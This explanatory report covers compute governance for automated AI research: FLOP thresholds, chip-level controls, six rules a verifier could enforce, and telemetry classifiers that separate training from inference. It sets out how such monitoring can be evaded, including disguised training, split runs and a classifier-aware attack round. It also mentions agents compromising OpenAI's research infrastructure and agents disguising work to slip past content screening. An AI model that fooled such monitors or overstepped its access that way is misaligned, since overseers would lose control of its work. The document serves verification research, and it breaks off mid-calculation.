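# Workload Verification and On-Chip Controls for Governing Automated AI Research

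## Why chips became a way to govern AI research

Workload verification means finding out what kind of job a computing system is running and showing the result to someone who does not control that system. On-chip controls are functions in a chip's hardware or firmware (the low-level software that ships with a device) that report, prove or limit what the chip does. Both belong to compute governance, the part of AI policy that acts on the computing power, or compute, behind an AI system rather than on its data or code. Compute governance developed in response to the danger of a company or state training a single enormous model. That focus is now too narrow, because AI systems at leading AI companies write most of the code and carry out a growing part of the research, and some of the gains come from better software on chips the companies already have. This makes workloads harder to verify, since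 a cluster doing research and a cluster serving customers can contain the same chips and, for much of the day, run the same models.

### Chips, clusters and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor that performs many multiplications and additions in parallel, the operations that make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors. Analysts often measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same capacity. A cluster is a group of chips, sometimes more than 100,000, connected by a network fast enough for all of them to share one job, called the workload.

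Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. An H100 can reach about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision common in training, though real jobs run well under that peak. At 40 percent of the peak, 10,000 H100s would need about 29 days to perform 10^25 FLOP.

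Training is computation that changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Inference runs a model with its weights fixed to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer or an AI agent's next step in writing a program. In an AI research experiment, a researcher changes the learning method, the data or the network's design, trains a model (usually a small one) with and without the change, and compares the scores. Most experiments therefore include some training and some inference, at a far smaller scale than the final run that yields a product. In automated AI research, AI agents write the code, run the experiments and increasingly choose what to try.

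### Compute as a lever

Progress in AI draws on algorithms, data and compute. Algorithms and data are information that anyone with a copy can duplicate, but compute is physical, and the case for governing AI through it rests on that difference. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives the standard argument. Compute is necessary, because the amount used to train the most advanced models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. It is detectable, because large clusters occupy large buildings and draw a lot of power. It is quantifiable, and it is excludable, meaning that a government or a seller can withhold it. Few firms make it, and one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, so a control would need the agreement of a small number of players.

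Governments have used compute to regulate AI mostly by setting thresholds in FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for a training run and a separate one for clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP/s, about the peak performance of 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

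Both thresholds depend on figures that developers supply. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of the field from a computer engineering perspective, Ansari (2026) found that neither the EU nor the US had set up an independent technical way to check that a reported figure is right, or that a developer has disclosed every run. Developers might also stay below a threshold by using distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), fine-tuning an existing model, or spreading a run over several sites. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly when training compute doubles every six months. Ansari reports one recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically.

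The other way to use this lever is to restrict chip sales. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Such rules depend on someone being able to tell, after the sale, who is using a chip and for what. The export controls provide no way to do this, and Ansari thinks this gap makes mechanisms inside the hardware necessary.

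### Progress on chips already installed

Software-driven acceleration is faster AI progress from better algorithms, data and methods while the stock of chips stays the same. A simple way to see the difficulty is to treat a model's ability as depending on a product:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Thresholds and export controls affect only the first factor. Suppose that training a model to a certain level of ability takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP today. If researchers halve that amount three times, without buying a chip or breaking a rule, the same ability takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold.

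The research that produces such savings can also go undetected under a threshold on training runs. A thousand experiments of 10^22 FLOP each add up to 10^25 FLOP, but each is a thousand times too small to reach a threshold set at that total. The threshold also does not count the inference compute used by the agents that wrote the code for those experiments.

Compute still matters, because both experiments and AI agents need chips. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) described compute as a limit on research that may tighten as AI removes other bottlenecks. If that is right, whoever controls the chips still has leverage over automated research, but rules have to cover what the chips are doing day to day, because the size of one run or the address where a vendor shipped the hardware reveals too little. How fast research could progress on a fixed stock of chips is disputed.

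### How much of the research AI already does

The companies' own data leave little doubt that AI does a large share of the work, but it is less clear whether this has made AI progress faster.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping on average eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. By May, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code that went into the company's production systems, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In a fixed Anthropic test, a model must make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person reaches about 4 times in four to eight hours. The result is striking,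 but the task is narrow and has a clear score, and the volume of code is a poor measure of research. Anthropic judged that its models could not yet build their successors unaided, but that this might come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

The essay is also one source of the current interest in verification. Anthropic wrote, as quoted in Scientific American, that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", and it wanted any such slowdown to be verifiable. Verification matters because a company that pauses while its rivals secretly continue only falls behind them.

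In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three public measures of AI development: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how a company allocates its compute. On the first measure, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Some of the ratings behind the figure came from Claude itself.

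OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), includes a comparable series, which estimates how often agents finish tasks from researchers without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) recounts. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. By October, agents were working 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. However, the mix of tasks changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the next, GPT-6.2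 Astra.

There is little outside evidence on the speed of AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic with unusual access and estimated that the company's benchmark scores on well-specified tasks were rising 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably caused most of this speedup. But this was not a controlled experiment, and METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also from METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the model abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

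The research group Epoch AI, however, saw no recent speed-up in its independent benchmarks as of August 2026, according to a policy report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt, and attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more compute and investment. Yet on 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that remark alongside figures from the company's safety report: AI writes over 75 percent of production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions.

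These reports can be reconciled, because a laboratory can hand most of its coding to agents and still advance at the old pace if the slow steps are choosing what to try and waiting for chips to become free. For regulation, the share of work done by agents matters almost as much as the speed of progress, because it shows that automated research is already routine and spread through these companies' ordinary business.

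In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Fortune). IFP proposes a conditional form of pacing, in which policy would encourage companies to move chips and staff out of a form of automated research once it crosses a threshold of severe risk, and into serving existing models, new applications or safety work. Such a rule would permit most of a cluster's work and restrict one part of it, so enforcing it against an unwilling company would require a way to tell the two apart.

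### Four jobs and three kinds of prover

A chip-level control might do any of four jobs. It can observe, by taking readings such as power draw or data traffic from which an outsider infers the type of workload. It can prove, by having the chip sign a statement about its identity and the software it has loaded. It can count the operations the chip has performed. Or it can stop the chip, for instance when a licence runs out. A control that does one of these jobs well may be unable to do the others. For example, a power meter may suggest that a cluster is training a model without being able to interrupt it, and an expired licence can halt a chip without revealing what it had been running.

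Ansari similarly sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and places counting under monitoring. Counting works better as a separate category, because the same tally can be used in a report to a regulator or to trigger a shutdown. The survey's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip counting and hardware enforcement, are also the least mature.

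Attempts to stop one kind of research may push chips towards the nearest kind that remains open. OpenAI saw signs of this in August 2026, when it had evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and confined work on the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the computing capacity allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, enough to make up about 85 percent of the loss. OpenAI interprets this as researchers finding other uses for the freed chips. The company imposed the restriction itself, and on only one class of model, so the episode is only a partial guide to what a law would do.

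How much a control has to withstand depends on who is being inspected. In verification, the prover is the party whose chips are checked, and the verifier is the party that checks them.

The easiest prover to check is a cloud tenant, a company that rents its chips. The cloud provider already records chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing, and the tenant cannot alter those records or open the machines. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer gives notice of a large training run and the provider confirms the notice before granting access. A tenant can still divide its work among several providers so that none of them sees all of it.

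A company that owns its chips, rather than renting them from a cloud provider, controls the machines, the records and the administrator passwords, and can choose which logs to show. Google is the obvious example. It designs its own AI chips, and its parent, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. A verifier checking such a company needs evidence that the company cannot easily forge, although the company is still subject to courts, inspectors and the risk that an employee will reveal what it is doing.

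A state may answer to none of these. It can guard its data centres, take chips apart in a laboratory and order its engineers to keep quiet. Ansari argues that against such a prover the realistic standard is hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than hardware that no state could ever break. Experts disagree on whether even useful verification between states is achievable. The estimates the UN board collected range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

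## What automated AI research looks like as a computing workload

A research project run by AI agents runs on a cluster as a mixture of jobs. Agents read, plan and write code, and they test their ideas with short training runs. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating text and updating a model's weights. Evaluations score the results, and occasional large runs check whether a promising idea still works at scale. Companies also run all these kinds of jobs for ordinary commercial reasons, so a verifier who wants to restrict the research has to know how the research jobs differ and whether an outsider could detect the difference.

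### Agents at work

OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents using an Epoch AI scheme that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with marked increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at about three quarters of complex coding tasks for inference systems. The heaviest users among the researchers run up agent costs of as much as $23,000 a day.

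All of this is inference on a large model, and it is the part of research that most resembles ordinary business. OpenAI found that 99 percent of the model output its average engineer generated came from Codex, its coding agent, rather than from ChatGPT. For its average lawyer or recruiter, the share was more than 85 percent. A contract review and the design of a new learning algorithm can therefore run on the same chips, with the same model and software. Volume is a weak clue, because the median researcher's use rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, but use in customer support also rose 32-fold. The reliable difference is in the content of the prompts and outputs. Permitted traffic of this kind is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year.

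### Experiments, reinforcement learning and evaluations

The agents then have to test their ideas. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which its agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers had closed about 23 percent in a week. The work took 800 agent-hours and cost roughly $18,000 in compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, at which $18,000 would rent eight chips for one to two months.

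Banks training fraud detectors and firms fine-tuning models on their own documents also run short training jobs on a few chips. Research experiments tend to come in batches of nearly identical runs that differ in one setting, and researchers discard most of the models after scoring them. A cluster's job records might reveal that pattern, although a business tuning its own model will try several settings too. Experiments also tend to use the chips less fully than a final training run does, which Denain and Wu attribute to waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging.

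In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and a weight update makes successful attempts more likely. The updated model then tries again. While the model is generating attempts, the job looks much like serving customers, except that the attempts go to a grader and the weights change between batches. A company adapting a model to its own customer service might run the same loop, so even proof that a job is reinforcement learning would not establish its purpose.

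An evaluation is inference on a fixed set of questions, and both AI researchers and customers comparing products run them. In research, the model being tested is often one that an experiment produced a few hours earlier and that nobody outside the company has used. A verifier could tell this from a record of which weights the chips had loaded, but probably not from the chips' power draw.

### The large runs

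Small experiments can mislead: Anthropic's result on weak supervision, for example, did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Developers therefore generally test an idea at increasing sizes before they commit a product to it. These confirming runs, often called "derisking runs" according to Epoch AI, are the most conspicuous part of research because they can occupy a large share of a cluster for days or weeks. They closely resemble the training of a commercial model by established methods, except that their code contains something new.

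The biggest training runs account for a small part of what AI companies spend on research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs behind released models made up 9.6 percent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Three companies are a small sample, and the figures measure dollars rather than computation. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Even so, a rule that covers only final runs would miss most of what these companies spend on research and development compute.

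### How much compute a new idea needs

If useful experiments are small, a size limit has to be very low to catch them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the first empirical estimate of their size. It lists 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024, and in their predecessors. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation used to train every model in the original paper, including comparison runs, and separately recorded the capacity of the hardware.

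A cap on total computation at the level used to train GPT-2, about 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, and so would a separate cap on hardware at eight H100s. The experiments for the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations needed a negligible amount of computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical operations and could be checked without training a full model. Some of these nine still needed many chips for a short time. One, a method of dividing a training run among chips, used hardware equal to nearly 500 H100s.

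The arithmetic shows how little 10^21 FLOP is. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, or 40 percent of an H100's peak, eight chips deliver 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s:

10^21 FLOP ÷ (3.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s) ≈ 312,500 seconds ≈ 3.6 days

At 15 percent of the peak, the job would take just under ten days. Eight chips are less than 0.01 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster, and renting them for 3.6 days would cost about $1,000 to $2,100 at the prices above.

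Half of the innovations across the whole decade used this little compute, but the recent ones used much more. All eight of the innovations dated 2024 in Barnett's catalogue used more than 10^21 FLOP, and seven used more than 6 × 10^22, which would occupy eight H100s for over seven months. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the amount grew 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be 10^24 FLOP. These estimates could be too low, because they omit failed experiments and most later tests at scale, or too high, because the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to use less. They also leave out reinforcement learning and any unpublished work from closed laboratories.

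Barnett measured how much compute it takes to develop innovations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines how much compute they save at different scales. It describes an improvement by a function f(C), where the new method with C/f(C) FLOP matches the old method with C FLOP. If f is the same at every scale, a researcher can measure the gain on a small model and rely on it for a large one, but if f rises with C, the small test understates the gain at larger scale.

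The team first removed components one at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. The team then trained a series of Transformers and of LSTMs, an older kind of language network, with up to 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The total gain over the LSTM, extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, was 3,360-fold. The switch to an early form of the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and the "Chinchilla" rule, a better way of dividing compute between model size and data, contributed a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

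That is a long extrapolation from very small models, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the multipliers are sensitive to the fitted trend for the LSTM. Their study also stops at 2023 and excludes reinforcement learning. It is still consistent with Barnett's, because in both studies the Transformer took little compute to invent and was worth far more to a developer with a large cluster. Its advantage was already clear in small tests, so a ban on large experiments would not have kept researchers from finding it. The Chinchilla rule is a better example of an idea that required large experiments to find. An earlier rule was wrong partly because its experiments were too small, and the paper that corrected it used about 10^23 FLOP, which would take eight H100s more than a year.

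This finding is somewhat reassuring for a verifier, since the most valuable ideas would eventually need runs large enough to notice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because their compute budgets were growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for different methods, and the past need for large runs would then be a poor guide to future research.

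### Six rules a verifier might enforce

Each of the following rules restricts some of these jobs, and each depends on different information.

| Rule | What the verifier has to see |
|---|---|
| Ceiling on single runs | Which chips worked on the same training run, and for how long |
| Inference-only rule | Whether any chip is helping to change a model's weights |
| Cap on total experiment compute | How many operations the chips performed, and which belonged to experiments |
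| Allowlist of models | The identity of every model the chips run |
| Review of training code | The code for every training run above a set size |
| Screening of inference content | Prompts, tool use and outputs |

A ceiling on the size of single runs is the easiest limit to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the register, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Suppose the ceiling is 10^25 FLOP and the cluster has 10,000 H100s, which would take about 29 days to reach it. If the register explains 99 percent of that month's work, the remaining 1 percent is 10^23 FLOP. That is far below the ceiling but enough for a hundred projects of 10^21 FLOP each,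 so the register can be good evidence about giant runs while being nearly worthless as evidence about research.

An inference-only rule also covers small experiments, because even the smallest training run changes some model's weights. To enforce it, the verifier has to distinguish training from inference on every monitored chip. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult from power readings alone if a state is trying to deceive the verifier. They are more hopeful about restricting the network connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections and an external connection that is fast enough for text but too slow for the data that chips exchange when they train a model together. This would obstruct a very large training run spread over many groups, but it would do little to prevent experiments that fit within one group. At the rate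 used above, 128 H100s could complete 10^21 FLOP in about five and a half hours.

A cap on experiment compute limits the total a company can use, however it divides that total. Barnett gives the example of an allowance of 10^21 FLOP a month, which either a cloud provider or a counter on the chip could enforce. A company with 10,000 H100s would use that up in about four minutes. If the cap applied to every operation, the company could serve almost no customers, so the verifier would have to separate experiments from everything else before counting their compute.

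*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how to make that separation. Scher and Barnett both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the paper uses a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence as its framework. It lists 28 ways to verify limits on research, many of which, such as rewards for whistleblowers, don't involve chips. One proposal is to classify what chips are doing from their power draw, memory traffic and the identity of the user, much as cloud providers look for unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Scher warns that this works best if a treaty bans training outright, and that most realistic definitions of forbidden research would be harder to enforce this way. Like the other chip-based proposals, this method applies only to clusters the verifier knows about, and Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster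 as small as eight H100s.

An allowlist would restrict the agents themselves by letting chips run only models that cannot do the forbidden research. Scher prefers a list of approved models to a list of banned ones because it is hard to rule out that a model can do such research. Developers could filter a model's training data, try to remove the relevant skills, train it to refuse, or test whether it has those skills, but none of these methods is robust yet. The chips would also have to prove which model they were running, and the closest precedent, copy protection for digital media, has a poor record. Businesses pay for the same coding agents that do the research, so a strict list would also exclude a popular product.

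Code review targets large training runs. Under Scher's proposal, operators of monitored clusters would submit their training code, and an automated reviewer would check that every method in it was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. Someone who had developed a new algorithm on a small secret cluster could then not use it on a large monitored one without risking detection. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues make the review more attractive, because a method that helps mainly at scale is much less useful to someone limited to a small cluster. The review could not stop anyone from developing and using an algorithm entirely in secret data centres. It would also miss improvements in data, which can leave the code unchanged. Scher proposes a separate review of training data, but the techniques for proving which data went into a model are not ready for use.

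Scher would screen the content of inference with automated classifiers that read prompts, tool use and outputs. AI companies already run such classifiers to catch other prohibited uses and could fairly easily add AI research to the list. Proving to an outside inspector that the screening covers every job would be much harder. A user or an agent might also disguise the work, as people do when they trick models into answering forbidden questions. Scher thinks the method would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters, because inference needs relatively few chips.

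### Two hard cases

Most of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, which complicates several of these rules. An operator can use most chips only to generate attempts and calculate the updates on a few chips in other machines. A verifier who examined one of the generating chips for an hour might correctly conclude that it was running inference. To recognise the job as training, the verifier would need to notice that new weights kept arriving, or trace the outputs to the machines that learn from them. A ceiling on single runs also needs to specify whether generation counts. If generation accounts for 90 percent of a 10^25 FLOP run and the rule counts only the updates, the run is recorded as 10^24 FLOP.

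Even a verifier who identified the job correctly might not know whether to forbid it. On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its training depended on, then restored it with heavy restrictions. Over the next two and a half weeks, it continued some reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra-class models. By its account, most of the computing capacity in those experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. A rule intended to slow research on more capable models would presumably allow those runs, but as computing workloads they are still reinforcement learning on a frontier model.

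An agent can design an algorithm without changing any model's weights, so an inference-only rule permits the work, and neither a ceiling on single runs nor a cap on experiments counts it. The agent will usually need a training run to test its idea, and those rules can take effect then. But some innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed almost no computation, and new code that calculates exactly the same result faster can be checked without a training run, using a proof and a few short tests. Agents still do this work badly, if their failure rate on complex inference code is a fair guide, so this gap in the rules matters less now than it will if they improve.

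Reviewing training code could catch such an algorithm when someone used it to train a model. It would miss one that only made inference faster, and faster inference lets the same chips run more research agents. An allowlist would prevent the design work only by excluding every model good enough to do it. Of the six rules, only content screening could catch that work while leaving the model available for other uses. Screening would have to distinguish requests by purpose, because speeding up inference code is routine engineering at any company that serves a model, and the finished code lowers the cost of both answering customers and automating research.

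## Telling training from inference by power, memory and timing

To enforce an inference-only rule, a verifier has to know whether a chip is helping to change a model's weights. Workload classification infers the type of job from telemetry, which is readings such as power draw and memory use that show how a chip is working without showing its data. Reading the code would be more direct, but companies do not want to show their code, and a dishonest one could show the wrong code. In the best published test, classification was right about 98 percent of the time. How far a verifier can rely on that figure depends on whether the operator is hiding something and how many innocent jobs the chips are running.

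### From readings to a verdict

Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) is the most thorough test so far, and its classifier is a good example of how the method works.

The monitoring program first uses NVML, Nvidia's software library, to collect nine readings from the chip once a second. They are the share of time the processor is busy, the share of time the memory is busy, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data traffic in each direction between the chip and its host computer. Taking these readings does not measurably slow the job.

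The program then cuts the stream into windows, normally 30 seconds long with a new one starting every 15 seconds, and reduces each window to 166 numbers called features. Of these, 117 are ordinary statistics, 13 for each reading, such as its average, maximum and spread. The rest mostly describe change over time, such as how quickly the job fills the memory, how well power at one moment predicts power a few seconds later, and whether power rises and falls on a regular beat. Training tends to produce such a beat because it repeats the same step many thousands of times.

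The features go to a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree classifies a window through a series of yes-or-no tests learned from labelled examples, and the trees then vote. The version meant for actual use has two forests. One separates AI from other work, such as graphics or cryptocurrency mining, and the other separates training from inference. The second forest gets only patterns, not absolute levels of power or memory, which makes it harder to fool and less dependent on the chip model.

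The output is a probability that the window contains training, and the verifier chooses the threshold for flagging it. With a lower threshold, the verifier catches more hidden training but also flags more innocent users. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for covert training to set a low threshold, and a cloud provider that wants to keep its customers to set a higher one.

### Why training leaves a trace

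A training step has three parts. In the forward pass the model processes some text and makes predictions. In the backward pass the chip works out how each weight contributed to the errors, and in the optimizer update it changes the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. For a model that uses all of its N weights on every token (a word or piece of a word), the usual approximation is:

forward pass ≈ 2N FLOP per token

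backward pass ≈ 4N FLOP per token

Training a model with N weights takes about 6N FLOP per token, and inference takes about 2N. With 8 billion weights, that is 4.8 × 10^10 FLOP for training and 1.6 × 10^10 for inference. Rahman and Tajdari treat this ratio as a physical limit on deception, since an operator can move the energy use around or train less, but cannot train with as little energy per token as inference uses.

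The limit is real but less useful than it sounds, because a verifier who sees only power does not know how many tokens the chip processed. Inference on three times as many tokens takes about as much arithmetic as training.

Training and inference also differ in what limits the chip's speed. Training processes many tokens at once, in large matrix multiplications whose speed depends on how fast the chip can calculate. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) describes these as compute-bound and memory-bound operations. But inference begins with the model reading the whole prompt at once, and this phase looks much like training. Rahman and Tajdari measured the amount of arithmetic per byte of memory traffic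 for 286 configurations of inference and similar forward-only work on an H100, and 101 of them (35 percent) fell inside the range typical of training. Measuring this ratio at one moment is therefore not enough to distinguish the two, so the classifier relies heavily on patterns over time.

The optimizer update may be the best of those patterns. It mostly moves data, so the chip's power dips briefly each time the weights change. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip was the clearest sign of training in their recordings, and ordinary inference has no equivalent.

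### What cloud providers already record

The policy case for classifying workloads came before most of the evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud providers check their largest customers' work on a regulator's behalf, and examined what information providers already had. They have billing, power and network records, and some also log how busy each chip and its memory are. They do not normally inspect customers' code or data.

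Heim and colleagues suggested a procedure in which a customer with enough chips for frontier training declares what it intends to run. The provider compares the declaration with an automatic classification and investigates when the classifier is unsure. Testing a declaration is easier for the classifier than finding hidden training with no other information.

As evidence that classifiers work, the paper cited 95 percent accuracy on data from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster. The figure comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which used seven sensor readings from 3,430 labelled jobs. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes those jobs as AI training jobs that the researchers ran and labelled themselves. The task was to identify which of 26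 types of neural network each job was training. Because the data included no inference jobs, the result cannot show that a classifier separates training from inference, although Ansari has since reported it as 95 percent accuracy "in identifying AI training".

The study does show that a few crude sensors reveal a surprising amount about a job. Weiss and colleagues raised the best score from 90 percent to 95 percent by summarising the whole job with averages or spreads over successive windows, where the earlier approach used one raw excerpt. However, they seem to have divided their data by chip rather than by job, so readings from the same job could have appeared in both the training and the test data, which tends to inflate a score. Heim and colleagues cautioned that the researchers had used standardised software on few types of hardware, and that even a 5 percent error rate might be too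 high when the consequence is a report to a regulator.

### Five rounds against disguised training

In April 2026 Ansari rated workload classification ready for use with cooperative customers but not yet with evasive ones, because nobody had systematically tested it on deliberately disguised jobs. Rahman (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and Tajdari (University of Virginia) published such a test two months later.

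The dataset contains 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours, on nine models of Nvidia chip ranging from a laptop part to the B200, a data-centre chip one generation newer than the H100. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 that were disguised, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work or idle chips. Overall, the classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. Shortening the window from 30 seconds to 5 barely changed its accuracy, so the method can work quickly.

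The classifier was also accurate on unfamiliar hardware. When the researchers left one chip model out of the training data and tested on it, accuracy was at least 99.4 percent for each of the nine models. This required varied training data, since classifiers trained on a single consumer chip often scored below 50 percent on data-centre chips. Accuracy was slightly lower on unfamiliar jobs, averaging 97.6 percent on undisguised work of a kind absent from the training data.

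In each of five rounds, the researchers invented new ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier on the results, ending with 20 families of disguise. The table compares a classifier trained only on undisguised jobs with one trained on other disguises but not the one being tested.

| Round | Class of disguise | Detected, no disguises in training data | Detected, other disguises in training data |
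|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other software | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods on one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading the work over several chips | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Designing the disguise with knowledge of the classifier | not applicable | 43–87% |

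A classifier with no training on disguised workloads is nearly useless against some disguises, but training on any of them helps it detect the others. Once it had examples of a specific family of disguises, the classifier detected every workload in that family. For families it had not been trained on, detection averaged 95.2 percent over the first four rounds and 92.2 percent over all five, and it stayed below 90 percent for five of the 20 families. One first-round family, designed without knowledge of the classifier, still evaded it about 40 percent of the time.

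Rahman and Tajdari compare the fifth round to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier, and call it a disaster scenario. That seems fair for a cloud tenant. But a state owns the same chips, can take the same readings and could build a similar classifier to practise on, so the fifth-round figures are probably more prudent for planning against a state.

The results on several chips, at most eight in one machine, are the most encouraging in the paper. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data in characteristic ways, which gives the classifier more evidence and makes evasion harder. The largest model the researchers trained had 70 billion weights, and they ran no tests on the clusters of thousands of chips that frontier training uses. They expect large runs to remain distinctive because of the communication between chips. They tested only Nvidia hardware, not the chips that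 Google designs for itself.

Two gaps in the workloads matter more for automated research. The paper's training categories do not include reinforcement learning, and its inference runs did not include serving many users at once, which a commercial AI company's chips do for much of the day.

### One hit for every three false alarms

Suppose that monitored chips run 100,000 jobs under an inference-only rule, and that 1,000 of them are hidden training. Rahman and Tajdari report a recall of 98.90 percent, the share of training that the classifier flags, and a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent, the share of other work that it flags by mistake. Applied to these jobs, the rates give:

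1,000 × 0.989 = 989 hits

99,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 3,029 false alarms

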